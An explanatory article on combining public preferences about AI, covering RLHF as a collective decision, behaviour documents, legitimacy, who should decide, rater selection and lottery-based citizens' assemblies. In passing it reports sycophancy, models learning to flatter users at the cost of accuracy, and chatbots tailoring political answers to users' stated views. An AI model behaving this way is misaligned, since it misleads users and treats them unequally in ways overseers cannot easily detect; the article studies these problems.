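# Combining people's preferences about AI: methods, voting problems and legitimacy

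## What is being combined, and what would make the result legitimate

AI developers and governments make choices on which the people affected disagree, such as how a chatbot should answer political questions or whether a more capable system should go on sale. Combining people's preferences about AI means collecting many people's views on such a choice and turning them into one decision. Much of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Political philosophy addresses when people have reason to accept a decision they dislike.

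### One request, three defaults

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a universal basic income, a regular state payment to every adult whether or not they work, would help the economy. The user gives no instructions about the answer. The model could argue for a side, summarise both cases, or decline. Whichever it does is its default behaviour, meaning what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for something else. The developer cannot avoid having a default, because training shapes the model's response even if nobody at the company thinks about basic income.

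Arguing for a side favours the people already on it. The balanced summary looks safer, and there is decent evidence for it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 disputed policies, one of them a basic income of about $1,000 a month. Each participant stated a position on an issue, read one answer, and said how far they approved of it. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all 20 issues, the scores were:

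| Type of answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 with no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Each side's approval is about six points lower when it gets the balanced answer instead of its own. That is a small loss on average, but it is larger in some cases. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because, they said, there were no two sides to consider, only people who were wrong. A balanced summary favours people who think the question is open, and it also favours the two positions that somebody selected as "the sides". A user who would pay a basic income only to parents may not find their view in it. Stray and colleagues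 concede that people can disagree about who counts as a side.

They did not test declining to answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains why a developer might like this option. People can quote a direct answer as the company's position. Agreeing with each user avoids that problem, but then the same system tells different people different things. Declining avoids both problems but is less useful, so a refusal most clearly benefits the developer, while the user who wanted help doesn't get it.

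Developers have settled this question in different ways. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in which otherwise identical users mentioned different political views before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered and moved toward the user's view, while Google's Gemma 4 took no position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and with almost nobody else, and Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so their restraint on other topics is a matter of policy rather than inability. However, Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, so a balanced summary counts the same as "I can't discuss that".

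### How a choice reaches the model

A developer's choice gets into a model largely by two routes, one of which is preference training. A model first learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. The developer then has it write several answers to the same prompt and pays people, called annotators, to say which are better. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and further training pushes the original model toward answers that score highly. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

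Suppose ten annotators compare a balanced answer on basic income with one that argues for it, and six pick the balanced answer. The reward model has to give each answer a single score, so the balanced one ranks higher for every user, including those who agree with the other four annotators. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this is a collective decision, although the engineers who run it usually treat it as a statistical problem. The standard method assumes that there is one shared standard of quality, which each annotator observes with some error. That is reasonable if the annotators are checking arithmetic, but not if the four think that neutrality about poverty is a moral failure, because their disagreement is then not an error that averaging can remove. Many prominent systems also replace the individual votes with the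 majority's choice before training, so the model is trained on the same data whether the vote was six to four or unanimous.

The scores also travel. No annotator need ever have seen a question about basic income, because the reward model extrapolates from prompts that people did rate, and from the people who rated them to everyone else. (The formula that fits the scores turns out to behave like a known voting rule.)

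The second route is a behaviour document, a developer's written statement of how its models should act. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Annotators, or other models standing in for them, judge answers against the text, and the developer uses those judgments to train the model. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant to give context on moral questions such as euthanasia "without taking a stance". Its sample answer on taxing the wealthy gives each side a paragraph and closes with a line about trade-offs, almost exactly the format that Stray and colleagues tested. OpenAI also rules out declining to answer, because it counts refusal to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering the user. It admits that the principle "may be controversial", since it keeps the model neutral on matters that some people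 consider plainly wrong.

Factual questions fall under a different instruction, to follow the best evidence. Whether a basic income would help the economy depends partly on facts, such as its effects on employment and prices, and partly on what one thinks an economy is for. Whoever classifies the question as one of fact or of values therefore decides much of the answer.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business can override, from defaults, which they can. Neutrality on basic income is a default, so a campaign group that builds on the model could tell it to argue for the policy. The same post gives reasons why models depart from the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the document and cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones later. *SpecEval*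 (2025), an automated audit of 16 models from six developers against each developer's own documents, found inconsistencies of up to 20 per cent. Timoneda's result for GPT-5.5 on abortion also appears to conflict with a rule against taking a stance, but the scripted users pressed twice for a direct answer, so it is not a clean test of the default.

Halpern and colleagues observe that writing the rules down only moves the problem of combination "one level up". Somebody still has to combine people's views about principles, and somebody has to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

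### Three levels of decision

People may want a say over AI at different levels. At the lowest level, they judge single responses, such as which of two answers about basic income is better. Above that are general rules, such as "present both sides of a contested policy". The highest level is whether to build and deploy a system, and how fast. OpenAI handles this last question largely outside the Model Spec, in a Preparedness Framework that covers the risks of very capable models and the safeguards they require.

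A mandate at one level does not carry over to another. When a thousand people rate answers about basic income, the developer learns nothing about whether a chatbot should become a main source of political information, because the task presupposes that it should. The lower two levels can also conflict, since people can endorse a rule and then dislike the answers it produces. Some of the participants who saw a balanced answer on vouchers or abortion may have done so.

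Responses, rules and deployment decisions also raise different practical problems. The public cannot vote on every response, so a developer has to sample a few and extrapolate. Rules are few enough to debate, but someone must interpret them. Deployment decisions affect people who never use a chatbot, such as a worker whose employer buys one, and users cannot override these decisions in a settings menu as they can a default.

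### Preferences, judgments and interests

A person who picks one answer over another may be reporting a preference, a judgment or an interest. A preference is what the person wants, a judgment, as used here, is what they think is right for everybody, and an interest is what is good for them, whether or not they know it. Timoneda, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, gives a longer list of what an AI system might be aligned to, which also includes instructions and intentions, but preferences, judgments and interests matter most for combining views.

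A developer can get different instructions from the same people depending on whether it asks for their preferences or their judgments. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 support a basic income, 35 oppose it and 20 are undecided. If the developer asks which chatbot answer they would most enjoy reading, each camp might pick the case for its own side and the undecided might pick a neutral summary, so the case for a basic income wins with 45 votes. If the developer asks instead what the chatbot should tell everyone who raises the question, 30 of the supporters and 25 of the opponents might decide that a machine talking to millions should not campaign. The summary then wins with 75 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about basic income.

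The study by Stray and colleagues offers weak evidence of this. Approval dropped by nearly 10 per cent when people got the balanced answer instead of one on their own side, but agreement that the answer "is fair" dropped by at most 2 per cent. This doesn't prove that approval and judgments of fairness are separate attitudes, since responses to all the study's rating questions moved closely together.

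Combining preferences means finding a fair compromise. Each person is the authority on what they want, so if two people want different answers, neither is mistaken. The task is to decide who gives way and by how much, taking into account how strongly each person cares.

Judgments can be wrong, so when people disagree, at least one of them may be mistaken. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the principle in 1785. It gives even someone who cares only about the correct answer a reason to count votes. The principle fails when people share a source of error, such as the same misleading article, or when the question has no correct answer. When judgments are being combined, people's reasons matter more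 than how strongly they feel, because being very upset about a balanced summary does not show that it is wrong for everybody.

Interests are even harder to combine, because asking people may not reveal them. Timoneda describes the best-documented example in AI, which is sycophancy. Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on their choices learn to flatter, sometimes by giving less accurate answers. A supporter of basic income may like hearing that all the evidence supports it and be worse off for believing that. Combining interests therefore requires evidence about what happens to people afterwards, and someone to speak for those who cannot answer, such as small children. This risks paternalism, because the developer usually judges the evidence and speaks for those people.

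An annotator's click on "better" does not record which of these it expresses.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Whatever the developer collects, some people will not get the result they wanted. A procedure is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to settle a question for people who disagree with the result. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right. A survey can measure this belief, but showing that the procedure has the right requires an argument.

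People's beliefs about whether a process is legitimate can be wrong. A company could run a pleasant consultation and ignore the results, yet leave participants convinced that they had decided something. People can also distrust a legitimate process. For example, a carefully run assembly could reach a decision that most of the country regards as rigged, having never heard of the assembly.

Stray and colleagues start from the practical purpose of neutrality. Drawing on research into mediation, they argue that it exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict. Their test therefore looks for the answer that wins the highest equal approval from the two sides. High approval would be useful to a developer, but it shows only that people like an answer. It doesn't show that they believe the company was entitled to choose it, or that the company was in fact entitled to. They also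 offer a normative argument, based on John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing which position in society they will occupy. That argument supports treating the sides equally, but it doesn't settle who should apply the principle to a billion conversations.

### Five tests

Five tests help to judge whether people have good reason to obey a procedure. None is sufficient alone, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, a weekend of expert briefings leaves participants better informed, but fewer people take part.

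*Inclusion* means that the people affected by a decision had a real chance to take part in it. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose a change to its Model Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final text. This process is unusually open for a firm but very narrow for a document that governs answers to people all over the world. Stray and colleagues' participants were all in the United States, which suits a study of American politics but would not suit setting a global default.

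Participants should also give *informed answers*, meaning that they know what they are choosing between and what follows from each choice. Someone deciding how a chatbot should handle basic income should know, for instance, that users can override a default. Each participant in the approval study saw only one answer per issue, so nobody compared the three defaults, and the scores measure how people react to an answer in isolation.

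*Fair weight* is about how much each person's view counts in the result. Equal weight is ambiguous because it can mean equality between people or between camps. If 80 people support a policy and 20 oppose it, a rule that gives the two camps equal weight gives each opponent four times the weight of each supporter. Stray and colleagues defend this rule as protection for minorities, but allow that weighting the camps by size may sometimes be better. Critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful and a powerless side alike preserves the powerful side's advantage. The reply is that the camps often disagree about which of them has the power, which is true but does not show that they are equally powerful.

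A procedure can pass the first three tests and still change nothing, so the fourth test is its *effect on the decision*, meaning whether different answers from the participants would have led to a different model. OpenAI reports that it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, but its staff make the final decision, so the public's role is advisory. Changing the document also may not change the model, since *SpecEval* found gaps between specifications and how models behave.

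The last test is the *chance to contest* the result, meaning that people who lose can see the decision and the reasons for it, and get someone to reconsider. A published behaviour document helps a good deal, because users can point to the text when an answer breaks it. It helps less with the differences that Timoneda measured. A user who gets a polite non-answer about abortion cannot know that another user got a real one unless somebody compares their conversations. Users also aren't told when the treatment changes. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the system stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but kept accommodating conservatives. Timoneda concludes that whoever controls such behaviour now faces no external check on its political content.

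## Deciding which questions the public should settle

An outside check on a developer could come from a court, a regulator, a panel of specialists or a public vote. Voting suits some questions about AI but is useless for others, just as it would be for setting the safe dose of paracetamol. Which questions the public should settle depends on why it should have a say.

### Fair principles instead of one true morality

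A developer that felt sure it had found the correct moral theory might want to train its models to follow it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that this would be a mistake. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, and evidence and reasoning alone will not bring them to agree, even if one of them has found the truth.
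2. A developer who builds AI on one moral doctrine therefore imposes it on people who reasonably reject it.
3. With a powerful technology, imposing values in this way can become a form of domination.
4. So the developer should look for principles that people with different values could each accept as fair.

People can accept the same principle for different reasons. A Catholic and an atheist might both want a chatbot to refuse to help with torture, one because human life is sacred and the other because suffering is bad.

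Gabriel's argument assumes that people are free and equal, which is itself a moral view. It therefore excludes from the start the view that only the devout should govern. Gabriel can reply that people need to agree only on rules for AI and can keep their other beliefs. That imposes less on people who hold this view, but they would still live under principles they reject.

Principles can also be fair without the public having chosen them. Gabriel suggests three ways to find fair principles, and a philosopher could use two of them without consulting anyone. One is to start from human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence have wide support but give little guidance on most of what a chatbot does, while rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. The other is to ask, as Rawls did, what people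 would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to be able to control it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. These guesses are plausible, but no actual people have agreed to the principles.

Voting and discussion, the remaining route, is the only one that involves the public. Gabriel argues that actively endorsing principles binds people to them in a way that a good justification alone cannot. He allows that less powerful systems may not need this endorsement. Published codes of AI ethics are a poor substitute for it. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 codes that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but companies had written the largest share of the codes, and the codes differed on what the principles meant.

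### A share in power

A separate argument is that many people are entitled to a share in decisions about how widely used AI systems behave, because they cannot avoid the effects. A few companies make these decisions, and unless the people affected have some control, they depend on the companies' goodwill.

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) frame the concern as one about unilateral decisions. They compare AI with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they blame largely on cost-cutting by BP, and suggest that competition could push AI companies into similar mistakes. The comparison supports outside checks because companies may decide badly, whereas the argument from power would apply even to a company that always decided well.

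One objection is that many firms affect people without giving them a vote. A film studio does not ask the public to approve its scripts, and anyone who dislikes a film can stay at home. Chatbot users can often switch to a competitor too, but switching does not help a job applicant whose CV an employer's system rejects, or a voter whose neighbours all get their political information from the same chatbot. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) considers democratic governance particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. If that is the right threshold, the public has a claim to decide how a dominant chatbot handles elections, but not its tone of voice.

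### Whether existing institutions are enough

Citizens of a democracy already share power through elections. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He gives five objections, of which two bear most on sorting questions. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Democracies already have institutions through which people share power, such as legislatures and regulators.
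2. New forums for public participation in AI would duplicate some of their work, at a considerable cost in time and money.
3. A society should not pay for a second system if the first can do the job.
4. So decisions about AI should go to existing institutions.

The time that public assemblies take is easy to underestimate. An assembly of 100 people that meets for four days takes 400 person-days. If each assembly settled one rule, a behaviour document with 200 rules would take 80,000 person-days.

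*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment, which gives existing institutions an even larger role. But the law leaves many choices open. For example, a newspaper may lawfully campaign for a basic income or ignore the subject, so a chatbot that only had to obey the law could do either.

Seger and colleagues add that existing institutions, though they need little new infrastructure, can get stuck in old political fights and work only for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. A Kenyan who uses an American chatbot, for example, cannot vote in US congressional elections. Kenya's parliament can regulate what companies sell in Kenya, but it has little influence over how an American company trains its models.

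Low trust is a less convincing reason to build something new. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think regulating AI is urgent, and that in one survey they trusted independent experts more than government or industry to do it. These findings are evidence about legitimacy in the sociological sense, but they don't show that Congress lacks the right to legislate. Rose, who worked at Meta when it set up public consultations, argues that participation can rebuild trust. He cites Taiwan, where trust in government reportedly rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 as officials introduced digital tools for public input. But Taiwan's governing party also changed in those years, so the rise can't be credited to the tools alone.

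Himmelreich is right to put the burden of proof on those who propose a new forum. They should be able to name a decision that existing institutions cannot reach or have left open. Such decisions exist, but fewer than the slogan "democratise AI" suggests.

### Whether preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to what the public is usually asked for. Their target is "preferentism", a cluster of views on which human values amount to preferences and an AI system should satisfy as many of these as it can. The part of their case that concerns groups is this:

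1. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and they cannot always weigh those values on a single scale.
2. A record of preferences leaves the reasons out, so adding up many such records may not show what is good for people or what they could accept.
3. So developers should not align AI with aggregate preferences. They should align each system with standards that suit its social role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree.

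A daughter choosing between a safer and a more private monitoring system for her father's care home might pick the safer one only because she has to pick something. A reward model would treat her choice as evidence of how much privacy she would give up for safety, although she may have no such trade-off in mind. Where preferences mislead, an AI's role can help show how it should behave. A good tutor doesn't write pupils' essays, even though many pupils would prefer one that did.

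This objection is strong against training on clicks but weaker against asking people what a tutor should do, because they are then judging a standard. Negotiation doesn't remove the need to combine views, either. Suppose 70 parents want the tutor to refuse to write essays, 30 want it to write them with explanations, and discussion changes neither group's mind. Either somebody applies a decision rule or the developer's default stays in place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems with different standards, so that fewer people would have to share each one. That would help with tutors, but less with a general assistant, because people disagree about what its role is.

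Two recent proposals try to build on agreement instead of preferences. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a separate paper with a similar title, describes a way to draw principles from people's reasons and values, and evaluates them partly by Rawls's test of whether a constitution is acceptable to everyone under its authority. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach in a fair discussion, using methods that need little computation. An approximation may predict such an agreement well, but it gives the people concerned no share in power, because they never took part.

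### Fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, reject two other popular targets for AI: doing what humans intend, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to systems that deal with several parties in different settings. For example, a letting agency's chatbot that is helpful to landlords may be unhelpful to tenants.

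Gabriel and Keeling also think that these targets have the wrong kind of justification. They argue that an AI system's operation must be justified to the people it affects. Those people hold different beliefs about value, so a justification that relies on one set of beliefs will fail for many of them. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process, because such principles avoid this problem.

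In the usual philosophical sense, a claim is something a person can demand as owed to them, not just something they want. Suppose three landlords want a chatbot to hide the fact that they must pay for repairs, and one tenant wants to know. Counting preferences gives three to one for hiding it. But the tenant has a claim not to be misled about money, and it is hard to see what claim the landlords have to mislead. On this view, a system can do what its user intends and still be misaligned because it wrongs someone else.

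Some people's claims are stronger than others'. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier paper, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people need the same hospital appointment and one has a claim three times as strong, a lottery could give that person a 75 per cent chance and the other 25 per cent. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot's rules, because a lottery between two rules would treat identical users differently and someone would still have to measure how strong the claims are.

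People who disagree about abortion may also disagree about which process is fair. Gabriel and Keeling's approach therefore needs independent tests of a process, such as whether it is inclusive and gives people's views fair weight. With those tests, the approach is a better guide than counting preferences because it explains why some demands should not be counted.

### Which quarrels are verbal

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, as well as whether it is desirable. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings:

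| What becomes more democratic | What more people get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Access to AI tools | An image generator for the general public |
| Development | The means to build or change AI | BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 volunteers |
| Profits | A share of the money | A promise by firms to give away part of any enormous profits |
| Governance | Influence over decisions about AI | Referendums, public hearings and citizens' assemblies |

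Some disagreements about whether a decision about AI is democratic disappear once people say what they mean by the word. For example, one person may call it democratic to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone can then build on them, while another calls it undemocratic because nobody asked the public. Both may be right, since the first is talking about development and the second about governance.

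They may still disagree about whether to publish. Seger and colleagues put governance first, arguing that wider access is valuable only if the people affected want it. The order of decisions also matters, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. In 2023 Meta limited access to its LLaMA model to researchers and others it approved case by case, but the weights leaked a week later.

Himmelreich's dispute with the advocates of democratic AI is also partly about what "democratise" means. Seger and colleagues count legislation and regulation, the institutions he prefers, as ways to democratise governance. The two sides still disagree about whether those institutions are enough. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject adding up preferences, but they are not arguing against public decisions, because they want the people affected to agree on the standards.

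### A procedure for sorting questions

Most questions about AI mix facts, rights and values, so the first thing to do is split them into parts. Four steps then follow from the arguments above:

1. Remove any option that violates a right no majority may take away.
2. Give experts the parts that evidence could settle.
3. Leave to individual users what mainly affects them.
4. Put the remaining value choices to the public, if their effects are wide enough to justify the cost.

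Rights come first because they are claims against collectives and, in Gabriel's words, "resist aggregation". Someone still has to list these rights, but courts and human rights treaties offer a starting point, so there is little need for a new assembly to do it. Gabriel also warns that earlier societies accepted serious injustices as normal and that present society may be doing the same, so the list should stay open to revision.

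A question is factual if the people arguing about it would stop once they agreed about all the evidence. The similar division Rose suggests, in which the public sets values and priorities and experts handle implementation, is too simple because implementation involves value choices of its own, such as how many errors to tolerate. Expertise in medicine or computing gives nobody special authority over these choices.

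The step for individual users protects them from other people's disapproval. The last step uses Ovadya and colleagues' threshold of systemic effects. The developer can decide questions that fall below that threshold, provided it publishes its reasons.

The weakness of this approach is that whoever sorts the questions may sort them wrongly. A company can keep a value choice away from the public by calling it technical, a tactic that Publix, a German organisation, urges civil society to resist. A majority can make the opposite mistake by declaring someone's private life a public matter. Developers should therefore publish how they have sorted each question, and a body they do not control should hear challenges.

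### Four cases

*Medical accuracy* is mostly for experts. Pharmacologists should determine whether two drugs interact dangerously, and a poll would add nothing. Patients' right not to be deceived also rules out comforting falsehoods, even if users prefer them. But experts alone can't settle how cautious a chatbot should be. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot about a mild headache and one of them has a dangerous condition. Experts can estimate that rate, but whether the chatbot should send all 10,000 to a doctor also depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. People who cannot afford a doctor may judge that differently from people who can. Medical regulators already make choices of this kind, so Himmelreich's objection to a new forum is strong here. Users can decide for themselves how much they want to hear about their own prognosis.

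*Political persuasion* leaves more for the public to decide. A user's request for a one-sided speech is a private matter, protected by freedom of expression. Researchers can measure how much a chatbot changes people's minds, but whether it should argue for a side when nobody asked is a value choice. That choice also affects people who never use the chatbot, because they live under the governments its users elect. Existing institutions are weaker here than in medicine because the politicians who would write the rule have an interest in the result. A majority of the public has the same conflict of interest, so any rule it chooses should apply equally to its supporters and opponents.

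*Sexual content* shows why it is important to leave some matters to users. Sexual images of children, or of real people who have not consented, violate rights, and no vote can permit them. But suppose that out of 100 adults, 60 want to ban erotic fiction for adults, 25 want to read it and 15 do not mind. A vote would ban it by 60 to 25. If people are asked only what they want for themselves, 25 read the stories, 75 don't, and no vote is needed. Gabriel cites views about other people's sexuality as an example of preferences that can restrict freedom if they are counted automatically. Some of the 60 may have a different objection, for instance that such stories make readers treat their partners worse. Researchers should test that claim of harm to others, and if it is true, the public has a reason to decide.

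Age checks are a question for the public because they protect children but take away some of adults' privacy. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) report that OpenAI said it did not allow ChatGPT to produce adult content, and that it set up an eight-person expert committee on users' well-being after an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission. Such a committee can advise on harm, but it has no special authority to decide how much privacy adults should give up.

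The case for letting the public decide is strongest for *the pace of frontier training*, meaning how fast companies build more capable models, because nobody can opt out of the consequences. Suppose experts estimate that a year's delay would cut the chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, saving 100 lives on average. Suppose also that the delay would hold back medical advances that would have saved 150. Someone who counts expected lives would reject the delay. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes, or who thinks it worse to kill people in an accident than to fail to cure them, might accept it. They can disagree without either being mistaken about the evidence.

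Real estimates would be much less certain than these, and experts would disagree about them, so the public would also have to decide how to act when they do. A right not to be exposed to grave risks might rule out the most reckless options, but it cannot rule out all risk, since roads and power stations kill people too. Legislatures could choose among the remaining options for companies on their own territory. Himmelreich's case for relying on existing institutions is weakest for people in other countries, who would face the same risk of an accident without having had a vote.

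## Choosing who takes part and how much each person counts

Giving people in other countries a vote on the pace of training would mean deciding who belongs to the electorate. The same choice comes up whenever a developer or government consults the public, and there are four main candidates:

| Public | What speaks for it | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | They are trained, careful and available every day | Almost everybody, and the developer picks who gets in |
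| Users | They know how the system behaves in practice | People affected by other people's use, such as job applicants |
| Citizens of one country | Organisers have census data to sample from, and a government can enforce the result | Foreigners who use the same system or live with its effects |
| Everyone affected | People have a say in what happens to them | Nobody in principle, but in practice anyone the organisers cannot reach |

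### Paid raters

The best-documented paid raters are those who worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came just before ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The team's small size made it easy for the researchers to answer questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, but the raters still agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers gave most comparisons to a single rater to save money, so much of this disagreement does not appear in the training data.

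OpenAI screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75 per cent. This is sensible for a task like spotting a veiled slur, but when the task depends on values, it favours people who already think like its researchers. The researchers wrote that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt comfortable identifying.

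Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged all this and did not claim that their contractors were the right source of preferences. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had gone further in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They surveyed 21 of their raters, who were more likely to be White and American, and argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect.

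Developers now disclose much less about raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that most of the detail about raters came from papers of 2022 and 2023. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) is one paragraph. Anthropic says that workers choose between answers and test the models' safety, and that it requires fair pay, but it doesn't say how many workers there are or where they live. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material without describing the people who supplied it.

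Other information is getting scarcer too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on a range of disclosures, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the drop, but some developers did stop publishing information they had published before. Outsiders therefore can't check whether today's raters resemble any particular population.

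### Users

Users are a much larger group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes ChatGPT's public release as a significant gain in diversity, because by January 2024 people in 193 countries could send OpenAI feedback. But most people who can give feedback may never do so. If 500 users click a thumbs-up button once each and ten enthusiasts click it 50 times each, those ten supply half the data.

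Anthropic trains on conversations from users who submit feedback or otherwise allow it, and may also use data from its employees' use of internal models. Both groups are likely to be more enthusiastic about AI than the average person.

Users and customers can also be different people. Ouyang and colleagues took their prompts largely from businesses and developers with access to OpenAI's models. They pointed out that such a customer might want a model that keeps people on the customer's platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

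### Citizens, or everyone affected

A national public is easier to define than a global one. Organizers can use the census to work out what a fair sample should look like, and a legislature can turn the result into law. But a rule chosen by Americans may also govern AI conversations in other countries, such as Kenya.

Including everyone affected would fix that, but who is affected can depend on the result of the vote. Whether a rule about essay-writing affects a Kenyan teacher depends on whether it lets the chatbot write her pupils' essays, which is what the vote is supposed to decide. Organisers can get round this by including everyone whom any of the options would affect. In a vote on the pace of frontier training, that means the whole world, including people not yet born. No electoral roll covers all these people, so a realistic version would sample from many countries and make a special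 effort to find people whom ordinary recruitment misses.

Who should take part therefore depends on whom the decision affects. Users are a reasonable choice for decisions about a chatbot's tone of voice. Age checks apply within one jurisdiction, and its citizens have a better claim than users to decide on them, because parents who never open a chatbot also have a stake.

### Choosing by lottery

A developer or government can't usually consult a whole public in any depth, so someone has to pick a few people from it. Citizens' assemblies do this by sortition, which means choosing participants by lottery, usually with quotas so that they resemble the population. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, describe the usual procedure:

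1. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers.
3. The organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education, based on the population.
4. A lottery picks a panel from the pool that meets every quota.

Organisers use quotas because some groups volunteer more readily than others. Suppose 35 per cent of a population are graduates, but 600 of the 1,000 volunteers are graduates. A simple lottery for 100 seats gives every volunteer a 10 per cent chance, but the panel will contain about 60 graduates. If the organisers reserve 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else, the panel matches the population's share of graduates, but each graduate has a 5.8 per cent chance (35 out of 600) and each non-graduate a 16.3 per cent chance (65 out of 400).

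The quota may have given invited graduates and non-graduates the same chance of a seat, even though the unequal chances among those who said yes look unfair to the graduates. If the organisers invited 20,000 people who matched the population, 7,000 of them graduates and 13,000 non-graduates, then 35 of the 7,000 graduates and 65 of the 13,000 non-graduates got a seat, which is 0.5 per cent of each group.

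Quotas can't correct for differences that nobody measured. In this example only 3 per cent of the invited non-graduates volunteered, and those who did may be unusually interested in technology or unusually angry about it. A panel can therefore have the right number of non-graduates without having typical ones. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes to AI, but each new quota makes it harder to find a panel that satisfies all of them.

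### Making the chances as equal as possible

The design of the lottery starts to matter when there are several quotas. For example, 18 people might volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Eight of the volunteers are female graduates, eight are male non-graduates, one is a female non-graduate and one is a male graduate. Any of the eight female graduates can sit with any of the eight male non-graduates, which makes 64 possible panels. The other two volunteers can only sit with each other, which makes one more.

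If all 65 panels are equally likely, those two people each have a 1.5 per cent chance of a seat and everyone else has a 12.3 per cent chance. But the organisers could give the one panel that includes those two people a probability of one in nine and divide the rest equally among the other 64. All 18 people would then have the same 11.1 per cent chance, and every panel would still meet the quotas.

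Older selection algorithms picked people one at a time, using a rule of thumb to avoid breaking a quota later, and did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, calculates these chances before choosing a panel. It makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second-lowest, and so on. Real pools have too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest probability of drawing each one. It then adds the panel that would improve fairness most and recalculates the probabilities, repeating this until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

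Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, the volunteers least likely to be selected had at most a 0.03 per cent chance. LEXIMIN raised that minimum to 2.6 per cent, while an equal lottery without quotas would have given everyone 6.4 per cent. In the median assembly, the older algorithm gave 46 per cent of the pool a lower chance than LEXIMIN's minimum.

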